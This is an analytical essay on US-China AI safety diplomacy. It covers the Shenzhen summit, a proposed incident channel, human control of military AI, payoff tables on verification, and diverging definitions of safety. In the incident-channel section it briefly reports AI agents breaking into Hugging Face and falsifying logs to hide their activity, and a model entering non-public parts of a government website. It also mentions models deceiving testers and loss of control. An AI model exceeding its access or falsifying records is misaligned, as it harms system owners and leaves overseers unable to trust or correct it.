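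Bessent expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July, but the two governments announced it again in September, when Xi visited Washington. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) mentioned its "next exchange", which could mean that officials had already met or only that the presidents had discussed the subject.

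The September summit also produced the agreement on an incident channel. CBS News reported that the two countries would speed up separate work on crisis communication between their militaries. Analysts thought these steps mattered because they created working groups that could keep a dispute from escalating, even though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

Before he left for Shenzhen, Bessent described a fuller agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Such an exchange would resemble the one on testing that Singer proposed. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary mentioned neither topic.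 It also reported on 17 November that neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss, so they cannot have gone into much detail on AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the promise from that interview, which differ from one another and from the Chinese account.

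| Source | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control of the decision | Use of nuclear weapons |
| Bessent, first version | Human involvement | Any military decision that AI makes |
| Bessent, second version | AI must not act autonomously | Major military actions |
| Bessent, third version | Human involvement in the launch | Major military operations |
| Chinese account, 2026 | AI must remain under human control | All AI, with no mention of military decisions |

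These differences would matter in a war. Suppose a commander launches a swarm of armed drones that choose their own targets. Bessent's first version seems to forbid this. Under the second, it depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. The third allows it, because a person launched the operation. Under the Chinese wording, which Global Times took from the state news agency Xinhua, an officer could claim that the drones were under human control as long as someone could recall them.

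VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting contains the military promise. Bessent may have accurately described what the presidents said to each other, but if Beijing later denies it, Washington will have no text to cite. China's public promise is only the general one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

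Trump then went further than Bessent, announcing on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, KJZZ reported. He did not describe them or give a date. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he had warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Trump's positions can be reconciled, because an arrangement between two governments is not global regulation, but they leave open whether the guardrails would restrain any American company.

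The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will reportedly discuss trade, including tariff cuts and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government had published an AI agenda for the meeting by late November, though the guardrails would be an obvious subject.

### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government warn the other quickly about a dangerous event involving AI. A warning would have to pass through several hands:

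1. A company notices that its model has done something dangerous and tells its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on.
3. Technical staff tell their counterparts what happened and how to limit the damage.
4. The other government checks its own systems, asks questions and decides how to respond.

The main benefit is that an accident is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory shut down an American hospital's computers, American officials might at first suspect the Chinese military. A prompt warning from Beijing would give them another explanation. They would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. A warning that arrives before the victims notice anything is more convincing, because an attacker would rarely give up surprise.

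**Domestic reporting.** China and the United States each have only some of the company reporting rules that Paul Triolo considers necessary. China's accident-reporting rules were written for services offered to the Chinese public and may not cover experiments inside a laboratory. California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the reports go to the state's emergency office, which does not conduct foreign policy. Under any rules, a company can report only the incidents it notices. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

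The two governments have not published a definition of the serious incidents that would trigger a notification, and experts suggest quite different ones. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

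In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website with health statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have. A low threshold would produce many alerts about harmless events, which officials might stop reading carefully, while a high one might delay the first warning until after the damage was done.

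Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command. The distinction is useful, but officials may not know in the first hours which kind of incident they face.

Technical staff have to be available at any hour to understand the alert and answer questions about it. Triolo suggests using existing safety institutions or creating new bodies for this, but neither government has named anyone.

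**Protection of secrets.** Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful alert could be brief. It might give the time of the incident, the systems affected, signs that help defenders recognise the agent, and a way to stop it. It would not need to include the model's parameters or details of its training. But any alert would reveal that a company had lost control of an agent, and the other government could use that fact publicly or look for the same weakness. The two governments have not announced any rules for handling such information.

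The channel exists as an agreement between the two presidents, and domestic reporting on it is fragmentary in both countries. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two governments were still expected to settle the details in the following days.

Even if the channel works, officials may not answer it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. A line between technical staff might do better because its messages would be more routine. Testing it regularly and using it to report small incidents in calm periods would give each side some idea of whether the other would answer in a crisis.

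### Weak agencies on both sides

Asia Society argues that distrust only partly explains why the talks have produced so little. It also points to an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power and the powerful agencies lack that knowledge. So even when the presidents agree to talk, their officials have trouble turning the agreement into anything that lasts.

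In the United States, most of the testing expertise is at CAISI, which depends on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. An executive order that month set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and encouraged but did not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Several agencies, including the office of the White House cyber director, wanted to lead the work. Trump had replaced the cyber director by November.

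Bessent has influence with the president, and he leads the dialogue because it grew out of his trade negotiations. But his department has never had a major role in AI, and he has few staff for this work. The National Security Agency has far more technical skill, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for starting talks with China.

China has a similar problem. At least seven ministries and agencies, along with the military, have some claim to authority over AI safety, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, has well-known experts but no power over companies. An American official who wanted to compare test results would struggle to find a Chinese official who had results and was allowed to discuss them.

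Weak capacity explains some of the record better than distrust does. The incident channel lacks staff and a threshold, and both require competent agencies. But the two governments did not jointly publish even one sentence about human control of military decisions, which requires no technical capacity to write. Capacity also depends partly on political will. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes within days of each other in November 2023, when their leaders wanted them. Weak agencies may therefore mean that neither side in these talks has yet made them a priority. Asia Society itself accepts that distrust and competition remain fundamental.

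Asia Society advises starting with a subject in which someone already has experience. Since April 2024, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. Neither the US nor China wants other countries or terrorists to have such help, so Asia Society thinks this could be among the easiest subjects for a technical exchange. Hacking is harder to discuss because each country suspects the other of doing it. This is a problem for an incident channel because most AI incidents so far have involved hacking.

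### What scientists have agreed

Scientists have agreed on much more than officials have, and they have the expertise that the official talks lack. The *International AI Safety Report*, which began at Bletchley, has an advisory panel that includes an expert nominated by China. The first full report appeared in January 2025. China and other countries backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States withheld its support.

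The report summarises evidence and recommends no policy. It is useful for diplomacy because officials and experts in different countries can cite the same description of a danger. In May 2026, for example, just before the Beijing summit, an essay from the Chinese think tank CICIR relied on the report to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. It also argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system of governance.

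Days after that summit, scientists, companies and officials met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should study. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, work at Chinese institutions. The paper also lists contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese think tank CAICT, but lists nobody from CAISI, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

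The document is surprisingly frank about the dangers of open-weight models, given Beijing's strong support for them. It recommends that developers deliberately retrain a model to cause harm before publishing it, to see what an attacker could achieve. It also recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which it describes as the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Another of its priorities is shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, so researchers in Singapore were working on a problem that the incident channel will have to solve.

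The contributors wrote as individuals and described the document as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", so Alibaba has no duty to run the tests its employee helped to recommend. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More research will not help if developers have too little reason to use what already works, and only governments or customers can give them more reason to use it.

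### Whether China keeps its word and whether talks build trust

China has kept its Bletchley promises to help build a shared scientific understanding and to keep meeting, although Truss predicted that it would not abide by agreements. No public evidence shows whether it has kept its Lima promise. The United States has also been unreliable, since it let the Geneva talks lapse.

The clearest test so far of whether Chinese signatories keep their promises is a pledge by companies, because anyone can check whether they fulfilled it. In Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, explaining which dangers would be intolerable and what they would do about them. Zhipu missed the deadline, as did several others, including the French company Mistral. By the end of 2025, 20 companies had signed and about a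 dozen of them had published frameworks, but no Chinese company had. This counts somewhat against trusting Chinese signatures, though the pledge was voluntary and was made by a company rather than the government.

Supporters predicted that talks would build trust. Trump was reluctant in September but announced "joint guardrails" in November, which might be a sign of it. However, KJZZ connects his announcement with growing technology outages in the United States, and Lee traces Beijing's new interest to Mythos. Both governments may simply have become more afraid of AI without coming to trust each other. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after it Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. McGuire told a panel that dialogue could still help build confidence, but that September's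 limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Declarations cannot settle either prediction, because a government that ignores them looks the same from outside as one that obeys them. The logic can be written as a rule for updating a belief:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if China keeps its word ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)*

Suppose someone thinks China is equally likely to keep or break the Lima promise, and two years pass with no reported violation. Because nuclear command systems are secret, there would almost certainly be no report even if China had broken the promise. The person should therefore still put the chance that China has kept it at about 50%.

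A duty to report incidents would be more informative, because a victim can sometimes discover an intrusion without being told. Suppose Chinese AI agents enter American computers in five incidents, and American investigators have a 60% chance of tracing each one without help. If Beijing hid all five, the chance that the Americans would find none is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. So if Beijing reports all five and the Americans find no hidden incident, the same person could raise the estimate from 50% to about 99%. A cleverer government would report four and hide only the most embarrassing one. The Americans would then have a 40% chance of missing it, and the estimate should rise only to about 71%.

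Washington and Beijing could also use the channel to test trust. A government that reports an accident its rival would never have discovered takes a risk, because it admits a failure that the rival could exploit. Neither government is known to have made such a report yet.

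## Where Western and Chinese safety interests part

The US and Chinese governments find it easier to promise to warn each other about accidents than to limit their own AI. A warning may embarrass the country that sends it, but limiting its best models could leave that country weaker than its rival. This explains much of what they can and cannot agree on, but on some subjects they also disagree about what counts as a danger.

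### Why stopping a third party is easier than limiting oneself

Rivals often cooperate against dangers that neither can manage alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of Chinese and American agreements to fight cryptocurrency money laundering, an effort that weakens neither country.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each government can take a precaution against terrorists that lowers its own result by 1 point but spares each country 2 points of expected harm. Each cell lists America's result first and China's second.

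| Stopping a third party | China acts | China does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| America acts | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| America does nothing | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

America is 1 point better off if it acts, whatever China does. The same holds for China, so neither country has to trust or inspect the other.

If the precaution is instead a limit on each country's own best models, the costs and safety benefits stay the same, but a country that limits itself alone also loses 3 points of power to its rival.

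| Limiting one's own models | China limits | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| America limits | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| America does not | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both countries would still rather accept limits together than have none. But each does better by cheating while the other complies (a payoff of 5 instead of 3), and each would be foolish to accept limits first. Without a way to verify compliance, neither country limits itself.

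Inspection can make honesty the better choice. Suppose a country caught cheating gains nothing, because its rival immediately drops its own limit. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating yields 5(1 − *p*) on average and honesty yields 3, so honesty is better once *p* is above 40%. The real threshold would probably be higher, since a country that had secretly trained a better model would keep it after discovery.

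More generally, a government will act without any deal if

*b > c + k*

where *b* is the harm it spares itself, *c* is the direct cost, and *k* is the relative power it gives up by acting alone. The condition for withholding a dangerous model, *sL > B*, is the same rule without *k*.

Rivals can work together on verification before they are ready to be bound by limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country took measurements at the other's test site, which helped to resolve those doubts. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that verification methods may be among the more suitable subjects for joint AI research.

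### Sorting the issues

The table classifies the main subjects of AI safety talks by this rule. An interest is shared if each government gains by acting even when the other does not. It is partly shared if both fear the same harm but each would take strong precautions only if the other did too. It is opposed if the two want incompatible things, or if neither sees a gain in acting together.

| Issue | Interests | Reason |
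|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and criminals using AI | Shared, where precautions are cheap | Both countries can be victims, and neither loses power by preventing an attack |
| Accidents that look like attacks | Shared | Neither wants a war by mistake |
| Unreliable models | Shared | Each country's own users benefit from better ones |
| Loss of control | Partly shared | Both would suffer, but strict precautions slow whoever takes them |
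| Open-weight models | Partly shared | Both fear misuse, but China gains users and influence |
| Human control of weapons | Partly shared | Both fear accidents, but faster decisions may win battles |
| Pace of development | Opposed for now | Neither government wants to slow down, and a freeze would keep China second |
| Military advantage over Taiwan | Opposed | One side's advantage is the other's weakness |
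| Spying and hacking by states | Opposed | Each gains from doing it to the other |
| Censorship and domestic surveillance | Opposed | Beijing treats as protection what Western governments treat as harm |

Official documents support some of this. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024 from governments and companies. The two sets overlapped strongly on unreliable models and on telling users how a system works, and at least moderately on every other kind of risk except privacy.

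Similar worries do not always mean common interests. Companies and officials in both countries want to prevent the theft of model parameters, but each side may be worried about the other's spies. The American documents also rely heavily on a Biden order that Trump has since cancelled.

### What each side means by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for threats to the Communist Party's authority as well as for accidents and attacks. China's rules forbid AI-generated content that "subverts state power", and they give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework lists "challenges to existing social order" as a risk. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the think tank CNAS, concludes that China's system of AI rules is an instrument of political control and "not about safety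 in the Western sense".

Many people in Western countries have nearly the opposite worry and consider AI unsafe if it helps a state watch people, silence them or keep them out of a job because of their politics. Beijing would consider a chatbot safer if it refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but these people would consider it more harmful.

Beijing's emphasis on political content may be an early stage in its regulation of AI. Matt Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that officials followed a sequence of "control, harness, govern" with the internet and are repeating it with AI. From 2021 to 2023 they concentrated on what algorithms and chatbots showed people. Then they pushed AI into the wider economy. They have only just started to regulate its social effects, with rules in April 2026 on humanlike chatbots that might harm children or cause addiction. Julian Gewirtz recalled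 that Beijing left internet companies alone as long as they censored content, then cracked down when it noticed the financial and social risks. He expects the same to happen with AI.

Chinese content rules already cover some of what a Western safety test covers. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has checked whether models give out information about hazardous chemicals, but it first classified this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden order focused on how much a model would add to what a malicious person could already find online. A content test can catch a model that gives the recipe for a poison, but it may miss one that corrects someone's laboratory technique without saying anything forbidden.

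Political controls may also make models technically less safe. Remler cites tests by CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing probably considers sensitive. The flaws could be an accidental result of training the model to avoid those subjects, but they would still put programmers who use the code at risk.

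Two governments can sign a promise to make AI "safe" and mean different things. They could avoid much of this ambiguity by naming the act they want to prevent, such as an AI helping someone make nerve gas. A joint promise to fight "harmful content" would do Western governments more harm than good, because Beijing could cite it to defend censorship.

### Loss of control

In November 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT weighed the severity and likelihood of each harm and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher, at medium, because they were much more likely, though less damaging.

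Official attention to loss of control grew in 2026, when Xi spoke about it in Shanghai and China's AI regulator flagged the danger. This shift could be consistent with CAICT's reasoning. As AI agents become more capable and more of them misbehave, the likelihood and maturity scores rise, so CAICT's method gives loss of control a higher priority. CAICT had also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

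Some Chinese experts wanted stronger measures. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for a law that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, suspend work on AI that threatened human survival. At the World Internet Conference that November, a group of Chinese and foreign experts proposed international emergency procedures, including a halt to risky experiments. Official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety, which suggests senior politicians were not yet paying much attention.

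American leaders were hardly more worried about AI safety in 2025 than Chinese leaders were. Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". At that point the two governments' views on AI risk were much closer to each other than to those of the researchers who feared a catastrophe.

Western and Chinese safety interests diverge over precautions. Officials can share the warning signs of an uncontrolled agent while giving up almost no power. But if they required laboratories to stop training any model that deceived its testers, a laboratory that obeyed would fall behind one that hid the problem. Each government would therefore want proof that the other was enforcing the rule.

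### Military AI and Taiwan

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 called for human control of weapons and promised to avoid an AI arms race. That promise matters less than how China defines the weapons it would restrict. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but one requirement of their definition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and few generals would want such a weapon.

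Both countries' armed forces are adopting AI. Remler cites procurement records showing that the Chinese military is buying systems based on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units are using AI for intelligence work. He also cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude to help with targeting in 2026, when they struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. He thinks large models are still better suited to analysis and planning than to weapons, because they use too much power, respond too slowly and work poorly under jamming.

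A limit on military AI is hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but software that ranks targets may run on the same computers as software that orders spare parts.

Western and Chinese interests conflict most sharply over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells it arms. If AI let Chinese commanders decide faster in a war there, Taiwan and the United States would lose roughly what China gained. Global Times reported that when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he asked for coordination on AI and pressed Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Neither president could accept an AI agreement that left his side weaker in that dispute.

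The United States and China can still agree to prevent accidents. CNAS (2023) described five kinds of risk that military AI poses to stability between them, and not all such risks benefit one side at the other's expense. The promises about human control made in Lima and Shenzhen barely affect the contest for military advantage, which is probably why the presidents could make them.

### Surveillance and spying

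Western governments object to China's domestic surveillance mainly on behalf of the people it targets. Remler describes a leaked dataset, from a server linked to the Chinese company Baidu, containing instructions for AI models to sort online material into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". Military, social and political content had the highest priority. The Party sees this monitoring as one of the benefits of AI. Western governments can criticise such systems and refuse to supply parts for them, but have little to offer that would persuade Beijing to give the systems up.

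Spying between states is a separate dispute, and both governments do it. Each wants the other to stop, but neither will give it up while the other continues. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* recounts that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump told reporters he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, who responded by bringing up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said. CSIS also points to strong evidence that Chinese state hackers have been hiding in American energy, water and communications networks, which they could disrupt in a war.

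Washington has dealt with part of this on its own. CSIS found no sign that the presidents discussed surveillance or privacy, but American rules that took effect in March had already banned Chinese and Russian software from internet-connected cars. The ban works without Beijing's agreement because officials can keep a car off American roads, but they have no similar way to remove hackers from a foreign country.

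These disputes can undermine cooperation against terrorists, even if officials share only patterns of behaviour, not names. A system that can identify someone planning an attack could also identify someone organising a protest. Western companies have to consider both uses before they share such methods with China.

### The pace of development

According to CSIS, both governments face the same dilemma. Each wants the best commercial models so that it can compete with the other, but fears that those models will create security threats it cannot manage. This looks like the second payoff table, where both countries would gain from limits they could verify.

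But the table assumes that each country's limit spares both countries 2 points of harm. Since a country directly loses 1 point by limiting itself, two limits are better than none only if each limit spares each country more than half a point. If officials in either capital think frontier AI is less dangerous than that, they will prefer a race, and inspections could not make a slowdown attractive to them. Verification is a real obstacle, and the one people usually mention, but it is not yet the only one Trump and Xi face.

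An emergency stop might be easier to agree on than a general slowdown. Zhou's proposal would apply only once someone had identified an extreme danger, when a short halt would prevent great harm and barely reduce anyone's lead. But the rival would have to believe that the emergency was real, and Chinese and American laboratories might each suspect that a warning from the other was a trick.

### Whether Chinese AI is itself the danger

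Remler argues that the gravest dangers of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds it. He says those dangers reach other countries through the Chinese state's own use of AI and through the worldwide spread of Chinese models. He identifies three kinds of harm from each.

| Kind of harm | Use by the Chinese state | Spread of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Better weapons, military planning and cyberattacks | Hostile states and terrorists get capable models |
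| Information | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Openings for spies, and Party views built into software |
| Economic | Dominance of important industries | Other countries depend on Chinese suppliers |

Much of his evidence concerns spread. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how often the answers reflected Party talking points. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese, and an update four months later scored 25.7%. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the bias was in the models, not in a filter on a Chinese website.

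The pro-Party bias of Chinese models is well documented. Remler also infers that it grows with each generation, but his figures show this for only one company's model and its update. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 25% and a model from Alibaba about 14%, but neither had an earlier version for comparison.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no data to China. Remler accepts this objection but replies that the bias and security weaknesses remain, and that software written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. He is right about the weaknesses, though a company can test for them before relying on the model.

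He also wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do and pay less attention to how far they trail American ones. This makes sense for attacks, since a hospital under attack is no safer because a better American model exists. But officials need both measurements, because the danger a Chinese model adds depends on what attackers could already use instead, and defenders cope better if they have a stronger model than the attackers do.

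Beijing shares only one of the six dangers in the table, and only the part that involves terrorists. Remler calls the position of people who favour cooperation on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety for its own power. But leaving Chinese officials out of a safety meeting would not reduce any of the six dangers, and Remler does not claim that it would. He recommends faster public assessments of Chinese models, classified tests and monthly meetings with close allies, and says the most effective policies weaken China's overall ability to develop and use AI.

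Part of the case is commercial. CNAS (2026) complained in August that Chinese models were displacing American open-source developers. That may be a good reason for an industrial policy, but it is not a safety concern, because it would be true even if every Chinese model were perfectly safe.

### The Chinese complaint about American AI

Chinese officials and commentators have their own version of this argument, in which the danger comes from American companies that keep their best models closed and a US government that denies others chips. Remler, who makes a similar complaint about Chinese models, reports that in 2023 Chinese military commentators warned that Western models, trained on material full of Western political values, could subtly influence their users.

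Mythos prompted a more practical worry in Beijing about hacking tools that American companies keep to themselves. American developers can reply that secrecy also keeps the tools from criminals, and that the flaws they find in widely used software get repaired for everyone. But American companies have little reason to examine software that only Chinese organisations use, so the repairs help China less there.

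The complaint about chips mostly concerns development and relates less directly to safety. A laboratory short of computing power may use less of it for testing. It also has more reason to publish its models' weights, which spreads the danger that Remler describes. Chip controls could therefore weaken Chinese AI while making the models China does produce harder to control. Nobody has shown how large this effect is, and Chinese companies have other reasons to publish weights.

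Each side sees its own AI as protection and the other's as a threat. The Western complaint is stronger on political bias and state access. American models can be biased too, but Chinese developers must follow Party rules about political content and cannot easily refuse requests from the security services. On military use and hacking, the two sides' complaints are similar, and a safety meeting is unlikely to settle them.

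### Western governments disagree with one another

Xi sounded more cautious about AI than Trump did at Shenzhen, and on global governance an American ally sounded closer to Xi. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that he would not allow anything "to control and stifle" AI, although he admitted that it had "some bad elements". Later that day Xi asked him to coordinate against its risks. On 18 November Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had said that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue.

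The European Union differs from both. It is as willing as China to regulate companies, but partly to prevent things that the Chinese police do. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some practices, such as social scoring, and restricts live facial recognition by the police. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, whether Chinese or American, must assess and reduce serious risks. The law does not cover military or national security uses.

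Britain has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators and its AI Security Institute. Some of its police forces use live facial recognition. It also stays close to Washington on technology security. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, Britain was one of ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains on 15 November. No EU country was among them. But Britain coordinates the international network of testing institutes, so it has not adopted Trump's hostility to international work on AI.

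These differences weaken Air Street's case for settling rules among democracies before inviting China. In 2023 it could expect the democracies to agree eventually. Three years later the United States rejects global rules altogether, and excluding China would not change that. Democracies do agree more on censorship and spying, and including China in talks on those subjects would add little but disagreement.

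### Whether Xi wants restraint or a diplomatic advantage

Xi gave up nothing by calling for coordination. The call made China look responsible compared with Trump, who had just rejected global rules, and it appealed to countries that want a say in how AI develops. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. In the same account, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", so Beijing did not portray him as opposing all cooperation.

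NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* suggests that Xi also hoped that week to stop further chip controls, and talk of shared dangers fits that aim. Even Zhou, who worries about human survival, argues that China needs an AI law partly to gain influence over global rules.

None of this shows that Xi is insincere, because a government that feared AI could have made the same speech as one that wanted only prestige. Beijing's domestic statements are better evidence. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* excluded international declarations for a similar reason, to focus on the priorities each country set for its domestic audience. By that standard, Beijing has some interest in safety, since the Politburo's warning and the standards committee's guidance are addressed mainly to Chinese officials and companies. But neither document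 requires a Chinese laboratory to stop anything, so Beijing has shown much less interest in restraint.

Trump may be more willing to accept limits than he sounds, and Xi may be less willing. In Shenzhen, Trump denounced global regulation two months after agreeing to an incident channel, and the next day he promised joint guardrails.

Beijing could make its call more convincing without waiting for Washington. It could publish the kinds of incidents it would report through the channel, or require its developers to test for loss of control before they release a model. It would give up more by letting foreign experts check the results. Its offer would be hardest to explain as a bargaining tactic if Beijing kept it open even after Washington had refused any relief from chip export controls.
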